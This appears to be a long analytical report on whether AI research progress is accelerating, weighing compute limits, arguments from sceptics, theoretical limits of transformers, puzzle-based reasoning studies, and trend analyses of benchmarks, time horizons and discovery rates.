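In practice, compute has grown rapidly, which has probably hidden some of these limits. Wiblin expects that growth to get much harder to maintain between 2028 and 2032. Until then, the AI industry can take chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses. If current growth continues, by 2032 AI will use a huge fraction of all three, and the next step up could be a single model that costs a trillion dollars or more to train. From then on, compute could grow only about as fast as the world builds new factories and better chips.

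### AI improves only some parts of the work

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which is what limits the growth spurts described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Here $A$ is overall efficiency, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both start at 1, overall efficiency starts at 0.5. A hundredfold gain in $A_2$ alone only about doubles it, to 0.99. The first tenfold gain multiplies overall efficiency by 1.8, the second raises it by another 9%, and a third would raise it by less than 1%.

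The feedback loop weakens for the same reason. A 1% gain in $A_2$ raises overall efficiency by 1% multiplied by the share of compute that the second process uses. That share falls from 50% at the start to 9% after a tenfold gain in $A_2$ and 1% after a hundredfold gain.

Even a small share of compute use that AI can't make more efficient can end an acceleration early. Take the earlier accelerating case, in which the elasticities added up to 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and suppose that AI can improve only the processes that use 95% of the compute, while the other 5% never gets more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for this model implies that overall efficiency accelerates only while the improvable processes use more than 89% of the compute. Their share falls below that level once overall efficiency has risen 2.2-fold. Efficiency then keeps rising, but more and more slowly, and it can never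 exceed 20 times its starting level.

The weak point of this example is the word "never". People would keep working on the other 5%, and would have a strong reason to concentrate on it once it became the main bottleneck. AI might also learn to help with it. Progress could then come in spurts, each beginning when AI gets good at another part of the work.

Which parts of AI research speed up first probably depends on how easy the results are to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger boosts for making a finished model run faster, which a test can confirm with few resources, than for designing new architectures, which take many resources to verify.

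### Gains that happen once

Much of the recent speed-up may have causes other than help from AI. Epoch AI dates the break in the trend to April 2024, well before coding agents could do much for researchers. Reasoning models arrived later that year and let developers increase spending on reinforcement learning and on inference, the compute a model uses each time it answers. Spending on both could grow very quickly because it started from almost nothing.

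Toby Ord, a philosopher who has published several analyses of these costs, argues that the increases can't continue at close to the same rate. According to Wiblin's summary of his findings, more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think. Going from no thinking time to a minute per question was affordable, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give ordinary questions 10 or 100 minutes each. Developers pay for training once, but extra thinking adds to the cost of every question. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human software engineer.

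By Ord's estimate, a model may learn only a millionth as much from each unit of compute in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. In pretraining, every word of the text gives the model something to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. That feedback doesn't show which step went wrong, and many attempts fail.

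A low starting point can hide this inefficiency for a while. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.1. Two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning raise the total only from 100.1 to 110. A third raises it to 200, nearly double, and a fourth raises it to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much again. In October 2025 Ord estimated that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million.

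The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others have disputed Ord's account of the gains. One difficulty with the account is that longer thinking can't substitute for a better model on hard tasks. In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of around ten minutes however much text it could produce, while the later GPT-5 got past two hours. Much of the gain on ten-minute tasks could reasonably be credited to extra spending, but no affordable amount would have enabled GPT-4o to complete two-hour tasks. The share of the gain that comes from thinking time therefore depends heavily on which tasks one picks, and the harder ones matter most for automating research.

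Wiblin also doubts that the argument is enough to predict a slowdown. AI companies first scaled up pretraining, then reinforcement learning from people's ratings of answers, then reasoning. Each ran into diminishing returns, and each time the companies found something else to scale. So the overall trend may continue even if each individual gain is temporary.

A February 2026 forecast based on the one-time argument was that growth in time horizons would slow during 2026 and return to the older pace of doubling every seven months by 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Horizons had recently been doubling about every 3.5 months. The forecast also included the possibility of a further speed-up if models became useful enough to accelerate research. Even if growth slowed, the faster period would have a lasting effect. Two years at the faster pace give almost seven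 doublings instead of three and a half, which leaves horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, a gain equal to roughly two years of progress at the older pace.

The slowdown hadn't clearly appeared by November. Time horizons can no longer test the forecast well, because the best models exceed the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR's estimate that month that the pace at Anthropic had nearly doubled counts against the forecast, but it doesn't refute Ord, since help from AI could have arrived just as the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

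### Erdil's forecast and Kokotajlo's reply

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who previously worked at Epoch AI, thinks the speed-up will probably fade before it produces an intelligence explosion. On 27 November, the podcaster Patel (2026) brought him together with Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the opposite, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

Erdil says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about the software loop. A rapid explosion requires AI to keep getting more out of a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. The feedback would have to last through many orders of magnitude of improvement, enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to consider this likely, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

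Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In 2025 Erdil told Patel to expect a complete AI replacement for remote workers around 2045, so this forecast has moved closer too. Erdil doesn't expect progress to be slow in the meantime, and predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Kokotajlo's best reply to the point about fixed inputs is that models could learn more from the same data. They currently need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and he expects automated researchers to remove limitations like this fairly quickly. A fixed supply of data would then no longer be much of a constraint. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

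The reply is a good argument against treating today's data requirements as permanent. But it doesn't show that automated researchers would find the better learning methods quickly with a fixed supply of chips, which is much of what Erdil doubts. If those methods show their value only in large experiments, the shortage of compute would delay the discoveries that are supposed to overcome the shortage of data.

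Patel had offered some evidence about data three days earlier, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A study for the podcast compared public training datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and found better ways to generate synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other field, so automated researchers might too. They would also have a clear score to improve, the pretraining loss. But this evidence is about pretraining, and it doesn't show how many such improvements remain.

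## The case that today's neural networks will level off at reasoning

More compute and better training data would stop helping if the network itself couldn't do the reasoning people wanted. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and François Chollet are the best-known researchers to argue that today's systems have this kind of limit. They disagree about what the systems lack, and so about where they expect progress to stop.

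### Marcus, LeCun and Chollet

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks pick up patterns from examples without reliably learning the abstract rules behind them. If so, they should do well on problems that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. Arithmetic used to be a favourite example. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses a model that was trained on 50 million arithmetic records and, by Marcus's account, still scored only around 70% on multiplication, which a pocket calculator always gets right because it applies the rule. Marcus wants to combine networks with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he gave AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an example of this combination.

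AI's recent successes in mathematics challenge this view. After the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He credited much of it to Alpöge's months of guidance, to Lean (software that checks proofs mechanically) and to mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics written for Lean. He doubts that the method will carry over to biology, business and robotics, which have nothing comparable. Earlier, in October, OpenAI had released a batch of new mathematical results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Marcus wrote that they might be a real step towards human-level AI or a clever use of Lean "with no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI had disclosed too little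 to tell.

Lean can check a proof, but a person or a model still has to come up with it. Marcus now argues mostly about which fields the progress will reach, which is a weaker claim than saying that networks can't reason.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that these models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His alternative is a world model, a system that predicts what the world will be like after an action and can use the prediction to plan.

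Yann LeCun argues that text alone will never produce human-level AI, and supports this with a calculation that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At about three bytes each, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. So a small child has seen roughly as much data as the largest models are trained on.

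Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as a moment earlier, while text is highly condensed. People who are blind from birth also learn to reason well. The conclusion applies only to models trained on text, and developers already train models on images and video. It isn't specific to transformers either, since LeCun's group at Meta used them in some of its world models.

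LeCun is also much less pessimistic about code and mathematics. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October that language models do very well at both because the sequences are predictable. He contrasted this with driving, which any teenager can learn in a few hours of practice. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him calling the models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as industrial video. This distinction matters because AI R&D consists largely of code and mathematics. Even if LeCun is right about robots, language models could still automate most of the research on their successors.

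Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well AI handles problems it has never seen. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his distinction between two kinds of abstraction. Neural networks are good at noticing that things look alike, but logic and planning require noticing that things work the same way even when they look different. Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". In March 2026, he said in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that models hold more knowledge than a person but have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge" when faced with something new.

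He was introducing ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of them in the more favourable of two test setups, usually in fewer actions than a typical person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post from the organisation Chollet co-founded, describes how the model worked out each game's mechanics and noted them in its own symbolic shorthand. This is hard to reconcile with a very low ability to recombine knowledge. Chollet can still reply, as he said in March, that the games require the right ingredients of intelligence but involve only very simple rules of cause and effect and minutes of learning. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level intelligence.

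When Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) was hitting a wall, LeCun replied that AI-assisted cars "aren't hitting walls, or anything else either" (reprinted in Fortune, 2025). In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus now lists LeCun among his fellow sceptics. But LeCun still wants better neural networks, while Marcus wants to add symbolic software to them. Chollet, another sceptic, wants systems that assemble a small program for each new problem.

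### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Mathematicians have a more exact argument, which starts from the transformer's fixed number of layers.

Complexity theorists study this restriction with circuits of simple logic gates, which compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority" (whether most of their inputs are 1). The class TC⁰ contains every problem that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates can grow no faster than some power of the input's length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal start from their earlier proof that a transformer answering immediately can't solve any problem outside TC⁰. An overview from August 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, reports that essentially all known results support the same conclusion.

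TC⁰ includes adding, multiplying and sorting, but it probably excludes many problems in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a long list of instructions swaps the cups two at a time. A person can find the ball by following the swaps in order. A TC⁰ circuit, which has a fixed number of layers, can't find it for lists of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has disproved it. Under similar assumptions, a transformer that answers immediately can't always decide whether a route exists through a maze of one-way streets, or what follows from a long set of if-then rules.

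The theorem is about lists of every length, so it doesn't show that real models will fail on inputs of realistic size. Instead of following the ball one swap at a time, a network can combine neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine neighbouring rearrangements, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps takes only ten rounds, and doubling the list adds one more. A network with dozens of layers could therefore handle very long lists in principle.

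### Combining two facts

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, looked for a limit closer to everyday use. Their example is a prompt that lists everybody's mother, then every mother's profession, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. To answer, the network has to find John's mother and use the result in a second lookup. They proved that a single transformer layer can't do this reliably if

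$$n \log_2 n > H(d+1)p$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in each list, and $H$ is the number of attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run in parallel. Each head outputs $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each.

The proof treats the layer as a problem of sending messages. Faye knows the professions, Grace knows the mothers, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Since Faye doesn't know who John's mother is, she has to tell Xavier about every profession, which takes $n \log_2 n$ bits if there are $n$ possible professions. In the transformer layer, Faye's message consists of the contributions that the profession tokens make to each attention head's weighted average. These contributions total only $H(d+1)p$ bits. If that is less than $n \log_2 n$, her message can't include every profession.

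Real models have large values of $H$ and $d$. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96 heads per layer, each with 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the right-hand side comes to about 198,000 bits, so the theorem applies only to lists of more than about 14,400 people. For a list twice that long, it implies an error rate of at least 18%.

A second layer removes the obstacle, because the first can bring the name of John's mother, Helen, to the position of "John", and the second can then look up Helen's profession. GPT-3 had 96 layers. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold for more than one layer, although they suspect that the weakness remains. They also collected examples of language models making this kind of mistake, but with lists much too short for the theorem to apply, so those mistakes must have another cause.

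*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for a single layer of a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer that compresses its input into a fixed-size memory. Switching architectures therefore wouldn't automatically remove the limit.

Another result from Peng and colleagues holds for any fixed number of layers. It covers tasks such as working out the output of a logic circuit, but it depends on unproven conjectures and applies only above some unknown input size. They call such results "mere warnings".

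### What a chain of thought adds

A model that writes a chain of thought can note where the ball is after each swap, then read its note before dealing with the next one. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps as the chain gets longer. With an input of $n$ tokens, the results are:

| Length of the chain | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, with no concrete example known |
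| Proportional to $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cups |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of $n$ |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The last row comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites related work by Li and colleagues, who found that a chain of thought lets a network with few layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

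The proofs show how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token in the chain records one step of the machine, so a computation of a million steps needs a million tokens. The token contains the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction it moved along the tape. For the next step, the network adds up all the earlier moves to find the current position, then looks back for the last symbol written there.

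With an unlimited chain of thought, the architecture doesn't limit which computations are possible. The remaining limit is the time and computation the chain requires. If the chain's length is the square of the question's length, a 1,000-token question requires a million tokens, which take nearly three hours to write at 100 tokens a second. A 10,000-token question takes almost 12 days. Merrill and Sabharwal consider the longer chains in their theorems impractical for a large model.

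Peng and colleagues also proved that when a one-layer model must compose many functions in a row, the minimum number of steps in its chain of thought grows with $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$. But with the constant from their proof and GPT-3's dimensions, this minimum stays below one step until the list has about two billion entries.

A more serious problem is that these theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued for years that the "reasoning traces" of language models are less than they seem, as Marcus recounts in *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM). If a model has learned to write text that looks like reasoning but contains no useful intermediate results, a longer chain won't help much. Any plateau would then come from the training, which developers can change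 without replacing the transformer.

### Do errors accumulate?

Long chains have another possible weakness. In talks since 2023, LeCun has argued that a model producing one token after another will sooner or later go wrong, and that it can't recover. If each step has an independent probability $e$ of ruining the answer, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Success over 1,000 steps |
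|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | practically 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

LeCun concludes that long answers are doomed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes chains ten times as long feasible, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Another tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible chains ten times longer again. The length of tasks that a model completes can therefore grow exponentially even while its performance on short tasks appears to plateau.

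The formula can predict either a plateau or rapid progress, depending on whether error rates keep falling. It also assumes that errors are independent and permanent, and neither assumption holds well in practice.

A model's errors can make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple task, the plan for it and all the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry out the plan. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer were much less affected.

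Errors can also cluster in particular tasks. On many of METR's two-hour tasks, GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. Independent slips wouldn't produce that pattern, which suggests that some tasks contained a step the model couldn't do.

Self-correction changes the arithmetic most. Suppose a model on the right track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and a model on the wrong track gets back with probability $c$. The chance of being right after many steps no longer falls to zero, but settles at

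$$\frac{c}{c+e}$$

A 1,000-step chain of reasoning almost never succeeds if the model is 99% accurate at each step and never corrects its errors. If it repairs 9% of its outstanding errors at each step, it ends up right 90% of the time, whether the chain has 1,000 steps or a million. If it repairs only 0.1%, it ends up right about 9% of the time.

An outside checker helps even more. If Lean checks every step of a proof and the model retries any step that fails, a 1,000-step proof takes about 1,010 attempts at 99% accuracy and only 2,000 at 50%. Marcus is therefore right that checking is a large part of why AI has done so well in mathematics. LeCun's argument is stronger where mistakes are hard to detect, such as when a research direction turns out to be useless a year after it was chosen.

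### Multiplication in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested whether transformers could handle tasks made of many simple steps. It used multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, each adjustable in size. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time.

Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples to test whether the models just needed more training. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out each step didn't solve this. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations in their training data, without learning a general procedure.

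They also proved that errors in such tasks accumulate, under conditions much like LeCun's. Their result has the same form as the self-correction formula, except that recovery happens when a wrong intermediate value leads to the right next value by chance. If such recoveries are much rarer than new errors, failure becomes almost certain as the calculation gets longer. The proof doesn't cover a model that goes back and checks its work.

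Peng and colleagues connect these failures with their complexity theorems, but multiplication is a poor example because it is in TC⁰, so the theorems don't rule out a transformer that multiplies large numbers in a single pass. GPT-3 failed to learn the procedure from the examples it got, which is a different kind of limit that depends on training. The experiment also came more than a year before the first reasoning models.

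### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models in a similar way, using four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In river crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks. Software checked every move.

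The main comparison paired similar models with and without a long chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on or off, and DeepSeek's R1 against its V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had tokens left.

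Marcus called the paper a knockout blow. The programmer Simon Willison thought it got far more attention than it deserved, and compared it to other trick questions that expose failings in language models.

The fall to zero looks dramatic, but ordinary slips would produce it too. A Tower of Hanoi with $N$ disks needs at least $2^N - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. If every move must be right and errors are independent, the chance of success is:

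| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time seems to lose the ability to solve the puzzle between five and ten disks, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. In the experiment, Claude often made its first error on the ten-disk puzzle at around move 100, which is about what 99% accuracy would predict. A more accurate model would fail in the same way, but with a few more disks.

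*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, raises three objections. The first is that models had to write out every move and could exceed the 64,000-token limit. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 tokens, so no model could have given it in full. This objection doesn't explain the failures at ten disks, where the moves take only about 10,000 tokens and the errors came early.

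The second objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. River crossing is impossible for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' failures on these puzzles as errors. This invalidates those results, but Claude also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

The third is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. Claude was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed that 11-move river crossing. The Tower of Hanoi has a short, well-known procedure, so a long solution mostly tests whether a model can repeat it without error. In the reply's tests, several models were asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. They could evidently produce the procedure, though it is so common in textbooks that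 they may have memorised it.

Retests partly supported both sides. In July 2025 Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the limit on output. The models still struggled at around eight disks, so the output limit wasn't the whole problem. On river crossings that had a solution, however, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

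That November, Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had separate copies of a model vote on each move of the Tower of Hanoi. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Voting works so well because the system makes a mistake only when several copies err on the same move. If each copy is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong on only about 0.03% of moves. The number of moves at which the chance of a perfect run falls to 50% then rises from 69 to about 2,300, using three times the compute. With five copies it rises to about 70,000.

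The system's instructions included the procedure, and each move had a single right answer for the copies to agree on. Researchers usually have neither a procedure to follow nor a single right answer at each step. Copies of one model may also share a blind spot and all vote for the same mistake.

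## Whether public measures show progress speeding up

AI progress has sped up on most public measures that go back far enough to tell. It's much less clear whether the pace is still rising, or rose once in 2024 and then stayed at the new level.

### Four measures and eight curves

The most careful public test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and a score based on the machine-learning problems in WeirdML V2.

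Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, and a third let a single line bend at whatever date fitted best. The remaining five curved upwards by different amounts. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Curves with more adjustable numbers nearly always fit old data better, so the study compared curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024, then checked the curve's predictions against the scores of later models. It repeated this, adding one model at a time, until the data ran out. The main criterion was the average prediction error over the six months after each cut-off.

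On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a kind of setting that developers haven't focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to detect.

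The result is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about the shape of the speedup. On each measure, several upward-bending curves fit nearly as well as the two lines. Epoch AI also gave the two-line model an advantage by specifying which systems were reasoning models, whereas it estimated the change in the bending line from the data.

### One break or a slope that keeps rising

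In a later analysis using scores from 1 September, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the best earlier models. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the older one.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress was 90% faster after April 2024, and that the time horizon accelerated by 40% from October 2024. The April date is hard to explain if reasoning models caused the change, since none existed yet. A likely explanation is that the line fitted to the scores could change slope but not jump, so it had to start rising faster before September to reach the scores that jumped that month.

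If AI is speeding up AI research, the ECI should gain more points each year than the year before, whereas a new training method can cause a one-time increase in the yearly gain. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out. A line fitted to the first six, from o1-mini to GPT-5, rises by 14 points a year, and a line fitted to the last seven, from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5, rises by 18. This hints at further acceleration, but with so few models the difference could be chance.

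Results over the summer didn't strengthen the hint that progress was speeding up. By mid-August the trend line had reached 164.5, but no new model had beaten the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, which put it almost exactly on the line. Including that score lowers the later slope to about 17.

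Todd had proposed a similar test in the spring, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did unusually well on coding tasks. Its jump could have come from luck, Anthropic catching up with its competitors, an unusually large training run, general skills that help with tasks of any length, or AI speeding up research. He suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases scored above the ECI trend. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.6 points above it and Claude Fable 5 half a point above it, but the best releases in July were about 2 points below. All these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Mythos Preview's jump looked larger on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index.

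### How much the time horizon can settle

The time horizon has also grown faster in recent years. In January METR estimated how long it takes to double, using both its original tasks and a revised set:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year at the revised pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
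| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Trends that start later show faster growth. Continuous acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single speed-up in 2024, because a later start leaves out more of the slower period before it.

The measured pace of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. The revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models hadn't changed. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for newer models, which made the trend line steeper.

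The statistical method adds further uncertainty. METR (2026) examined this in March, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released the month before. The standard method assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours, a $\beta$ of 1 predicts 99.9% success on one-minute tasks, and a $\beta$ of 0.6 predicts 98%. Occasional failures on trivial tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve. A flatter curve also predicts more success on very long tasks, where there are few results to correct it, so the estimated horizon can be too long.

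This has a strange consequence. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, which can only improve the model's record, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable choices moved it further:

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
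| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks and the correction together | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The correction for human times is very uncertain. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's estimated true length, and the factor is 4 for tasks that nobody has timed. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length.

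Lowering a horizon estimate from 12 hours to about 7 is a large change in hours, but it removes only three-quarters of a doubling, or two to three months of progress at the recent pace. Differences of this size barely affect the conclusion that horizons have grown rapidly since 2023. They could easily determine whether the newest model seems to mark a further acceleration, especially since several of the corrections lower the newest estimates most.

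The tasks aren't informative about time horizons (the task length at which a model fails half the time) above 16 hours. None takes a person longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 already solved many of the long ones. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence, reports that it succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a model completes nearly every task, the data can't show how much harder the tasks would have to be before it failed half the time.

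Cotra also describes a way for the time horizon to accelerate without AI improving any faster. An hour of debugging is hard to divide between several people because each step depends on the last, but a month-long project can usually be split into smaller pieces. If AI agents become good at 80-hour tasks and at splitting up work, they might soon manage many projects that would take one person a year. The measured horizon would then rise sharply because very long tasks are less difficult than their length suggests. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead.

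METR found that a steady exponential fitted the growth up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but that period ends before most of the growth in dispute. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which uses the revised tasks, found four reasonable curves that fitted the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Discoveries

Benchmarks measure performance on problems that someone has already written down. If AI is speeding up research more broadly, people should also be making discoveries faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) checked public records up to early August for signs of this. It found a sharp acceleration in security, a likely one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and according to the note, mistakes probably remain.

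The security figures are counts of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might exploit. cURL is a widely used program for transferring data, and OpenSSL is an encryption library.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
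| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Only 15 of the 36 reports for cURL and 1.3% of Microsoft's credit AI. The totals also depend on how hard people looked. Companies have recently spent a lot on searching for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview to find and fix them. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly, though exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

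Progress in mathematics is harder to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to a public archive rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. A better test is how fast mathematicians solve problems from lists drawn up in advance. By August 2026, AI had helped solve three problems that year from the well-known lists METR tracked. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

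The evidence became much stronger in autumn 2026. People had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by August, 26 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them. AI seems to have solved a second in September, according to Todd, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Although the list is short, what appear to be two more solutions in three months are hard to explain without a large acceleration.

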